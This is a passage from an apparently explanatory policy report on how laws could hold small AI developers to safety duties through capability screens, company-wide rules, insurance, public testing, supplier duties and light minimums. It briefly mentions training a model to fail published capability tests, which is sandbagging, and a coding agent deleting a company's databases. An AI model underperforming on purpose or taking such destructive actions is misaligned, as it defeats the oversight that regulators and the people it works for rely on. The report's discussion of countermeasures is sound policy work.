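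A federal law could take that choice away from the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar them from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state might then be unable to require release reports from the startup at 3 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal law required nothing of that startup. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not yet published the bill, and its wording will determine whether such state laws could cover smaller developers.

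## Ways to hold small developers to safety rules

Lawmakers could reach careless small developers by abolishing the compute and revenue thresholds, but that would put the same duties on many harmless teams. They could instead regulate developers according to what their models can do, require insurers or suppliers to do some of the checking, pay for tests with public money, or place a few light duties on every developer. These options address different causes of carelessness. Free testing, for example, helps a startup that can't afford specialists, but it doesn't stop a founder from ignoring the results.

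### Duties triggered by what a model can do

A capability trigger imposes duties on a developer when its model shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a defended company network, regardless of the developer's revenue or computing power. The rule can therefore reach a distilled or fine-tuned model that falls far below every compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, write a definition based on the abilities that create the risks these laws address.

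EU law defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Small developers' models usually lag behind those, so one could be as dangerous as last year's most advanced ones and still fall outside the definition. A fixed standard, such as whether a model can complete a particular simulated attack, wouldn't have this gap.

Developers could run the test themselves, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties. They also write that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, especially while a model is in training. The law could reduce the incentive not to look by requiring the test for every broadly capable model, or by having a government body run it.

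A cheap first screen could begin with a short form on which developers state which model they started from and what data they added. A team whose model only sorts dog videos would need to do nothing more. The others would run standard automated tests of their models' hacking and biology abilities. A hundred long simulated attacks would cost about $4,600, based on AISI's costs for GLM-5.2. Only models that scored above a set level would need a full test by specialists.

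Suppose 10 of 100 small developers have a dangerous system, a screen costs $5,000 and a full test costs $5 million. If the screen flags nine of the dangerous systems and nine of the harmless ones, 18 developers need the full test. The total cost is about $90 million, compared with $500 million for fully testing all 100, but the screen misses one dangerous system.

Developers could also evade the screen, for example by training a model to fail the published tests. The testers would need some secret tasks, and might have to fine-tune an open-weight model briefly to bring out abilities it had hidden or lost. Both measures would raise the cost. A capability test also would not reveal that a developer had left its database open to the internet.

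### Rules for the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They think spending is easier to track than training compute. To measure compute, a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

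Company-wide rules can also deal with dangers that don't come from any single model. A thief might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models that could be alarming in combination, even if neither is alarming alone. One is a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge.

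Their examples of possible duties, none of which they endorse, include regular reports on new dangerous abilities, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. At a well-funded startup, such rules would address the lack of people who can object. Under the planned-spending clause, a startup with $3 billion in the bank and plans to spend $1.2 billion this year would have duties before it had earned anything.

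*Be It Enacted*, a federal proposal Ball published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, applies the same idea. He argues that the public has an obvious interest in how Safe Superintelligence handles risk, since the company intends to release nothing until it has built superintelligence.

Companies might try to split their research among several legal entities to stay below the regulatory threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognize this tactic, because banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control. They also note that only a few companies are near the frontier.

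Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed company rules deliberately exclude smaller firms, to spare startups the burden and because regulators have limited time and expertise. The rules therefore do nothing about carelessness at small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" if that happens. They suggest a second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms had such systems. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on who can possess powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

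### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance is aimed at judgment-proof developers, which could not pay for an accident they caused. If premiums fall when a developer takes more care, it has a reason to be careful despite being unable to pay. Pollution from small oil producers in Texas fell after insurance became compulsory. A bond is simpler. The developer sets aside money, or gets a guarantor to promise it, and the state can claim that money after an accident.

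To set a premium, an insurer needs to know roughly how often accidents happen and how much they cost, and it must be able to tell careful customers from careless ones. Rare AI disasters provide almost no such data. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits, neither of which helps to price an attack on a power grid. If the yearly chance of a full loss on a $50 million policy is somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, the expected yearly loss is between $50,000 and $1 million. A cautious insurer would charge near the top of that range or refuse to sell the policy.

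Insurers also need losses to be mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers can pay for the few who have accidents, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

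Some insurance cover exists in 2026, but the amounts are small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The largest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but the head of the AI insurer Testudo said "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in the papers for its stock market listing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

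Ordinary business insurance is becoming less useful for AI accidents. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some of the new AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large models. Cyber insurers have been more willing to cover AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a customer with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins, so one might not have paid when a coding agent with valid credentials deleted a software company's databases in April 2026.

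A $50 million policy would also be too small to change some decisions. In the earlier example, a $2 million precaution cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.8 percentage points. If a firm with $50 million in assets added $50 million of insurance, the precaution would reduce the firm's and the insurer's expected losses by $0.4 million each. Their combined saving of $0.8 million would be less than the precaution's cost, so neither would have enough reason to insist on it.

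Insurance could still help with smaller accidents, and it brings in an outsider who has money at stake. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test an AI system in simulations before agreeing to cover it. A $1 million premium would be a heavy but possibly bearable cost for a startup with a $20 million budget. But if no insurer would sell the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban on careful and careless startups alike.

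Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing another idea from nuclear power. A federal body would certify developers with good safety practices, and their liability would then be capped. The cap might attract large labs, which have a lot to lose in court. It would do little for a developer with $50 million, because a $500 million cap would be ten times what anyone could collect from that developer.

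### Tests at public expense

If a government tests a small developer's model for free, the fixed cost of testing is no longer a reason to skip it. CAISI and AISI already do some of this, but they tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models only after release.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, argues for testing before general release. The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the expected harm, but developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a regulator can't observe what they privately believe. The paper proposes that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or should begin with limited trials. After the trials, the regulator either allows the release or withdraws the system. In the paper's economic model, this gives the best outcome for society. For an open-weight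 model, the trials would have to take place on computers controlled by the developer or the state.

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Small firms get priority and usually pay nothing. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. The sandboxes are better suited to testing products such as medical software than to finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which takes specialised testers and secure facilities.

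Free testing could fail if it causes delays, because a startup short of cash could run out of money while it waits. The law would need to set a deadline after which the developer could release the model, or provide enough funding to prevent a queue. With the illustrative figures above, testing the 18 flagged models would cost taxpayers $90 million. A voluntary programme would also attract the developers who already worried about safety, so the state would probably have to make the test compulsory to reach the careless ones, and give someone the power to stop a release if the results were bad.

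### Duties on suppliers

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists the actors a law could target, from chip makers to end users, and advises policymakers to look for the one best placed to prevent a particular harm. For harms from small developers, that actor may be a supplier, because there are far fewer cloud computing companies and developers of strong open-weight models than teams that use their services or models.

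Cloud companies could check who their customers are and report very large training runs. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed duties of this kind for foreign customers. A run of 10^26 operations would be hard to miss because it would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. The checks would require little more than paperwork from an honest startup. But the fine-tuning run priced earlier would take just over three days on eight chips. That would look like ordinary business to a cloud company, and a team could also do it on its own hardware. Customer checks would therefore work better against a secretive, well-funded startup than against a team of five.

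Companies that fine-tune models for customers can see more than companies that only rent out chips, since they handle the training data. They could look for material on pathogens or attack software and ask the customer to explain it. A malicious customer might then rent chips elsewhere, but the check could stop a careless one.

The developer of a strong open-weight model is in the best position to deal with the risks of fine-tuning. Before release, it could fine-tune the model for biology and hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and hold the model back if the result was too dangerous. If 200 small teams later altered the model, that one test would have covered much of the risk from all of them, and none of them would have had to pay for it. Nuclear plant operators are liable for harm that outsiders cause if poor security made it possible. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should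 likewise stay responsible for misuse of their systems.

A strict version of this duty could end the release of strong open-weight models in the countries that adopt it, along with much of the research that depends on them. It might also achieve little if only one country adopted it, since an American law could do little to stop people from downloading Z.ai's and Moonshot's models from servers abroad. The original test also couldn't account for data or methods that a team might add later but that didn't exist at the time of release.

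### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A rule that targets only the company building the final application may cause the supplier of its AI model to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) models this mathematically. In the paper's model, a developer first invests in the safety of a general-purpose AI system. An application company then improves the system for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes, and the two companies share the revenue.

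In the simplest version, the model maker brings safety to a level *a* at a cost of *a*². The application company raises it to *b* at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². The product earns revenue equal to *b*, so a safer product earns more. If the companies split the revenue equally, a weak rule can backfire as follows:

1. Without any rule, the model maker brings safety to 0.25 and the application company adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.19.
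2. The regulator requires the application company to sell a product with safety of at least 0.40, which is less than the companies already provide.
3. The model maker now knows that the product must reach 0.40 even if it does nothing. If it stops investing in safety, its share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves costs of 0.06, so its profit rises slightly.
4. The application company can still make a small profit by complying, so it does all the work itself and stops at 0.40.

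The table applies the formulas to several rules. All of the figures are in the model's own units.

| Rule | Model maker's safety work | Application company's safety work | Total safety | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Application company must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Application company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
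| Application company must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model maker must reach 0.50, application company 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than having no rule. A strict rule on the application company raises safety but takes away all of that company's profit. If both companies have duties, the product is as safe as under the strict rule, and both earn more than they would without a rule. Even without a rule, each company wants the other to invest more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so.

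Laufer and colleagues also analysed a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and solved it for 105,651 combinations of rules. They proved that, with costs like those in the example, at least one weak rule backfires whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. Rules that applied only to the model maker never backfired.

The result depends on the assumption that safer products earn more. A hospital may well pay extra for software that makes fewer errors in patients' notes. It is less likely to pay extra for an AI model that a terrorist can't use to make a weapon, because most of the benefit goes to strangers. If customers pay nothing for safety, the companies in the theoretical model invest nothing in it without a rule, so no rule can make safety worse. The risk that a rule will backfire is therefore clearest for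 ordinary product safety. Large labs do spend money to prevent catastrophes, perhaps from conviction or fear for their reputation, but the theoretical model leaves out those motives.

The economic model also fits open-weight AI poorly. A developer that gives its AI away receives no share of what a fine-tuner earns, so in the economic model it has no safety spending to cut. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, whereas the second company in the economic model can only add safety. Laufer cautions, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It still gives lawmakers a reason to check how a large lab would respond before they place a modest duty on the startups that buy from it.

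### A light minimum for everyone

Some duties are cheap enough to apply to every developer of a broadly capable model. Rules could require each developer to report serious incidents, let employees warn the authorities, and take basic security measures such as putting a password on its databases. If these duties took 40 hours a year at $100 an hour, they would cost a developer $4,000 a year.

A short checklist of security rules would address the kind of mistake that exposed DeepSeek's chat logs, but it would not protect a model from a foreign intelligence service. A developer whose model scored high on the capability screen would need much stronger security, which a team of five might be unable to provide without moving the model to a specialist host.

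Incident reports would help regulators find careless developers and compare small ones with large ones. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, and contrasts this with doubts about whether US state laws are equipped for such events. But developers can report only the incidents they notice, and they may fear the consequences of reporting them. Aviation partly addresses this fear. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

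Whistleblower protection costs a firm almost nothing until someone uses it. Few complaints stay anonymous in a tiny team, so the law has to protect employees whose names are known. The agency that receives a warning also has to act faster than OSHA did over OceanGate. A hobbyist who works alone has no colleague to report him, and an anonymous team can ignore all these duties until someone traces a harmful model back to it.
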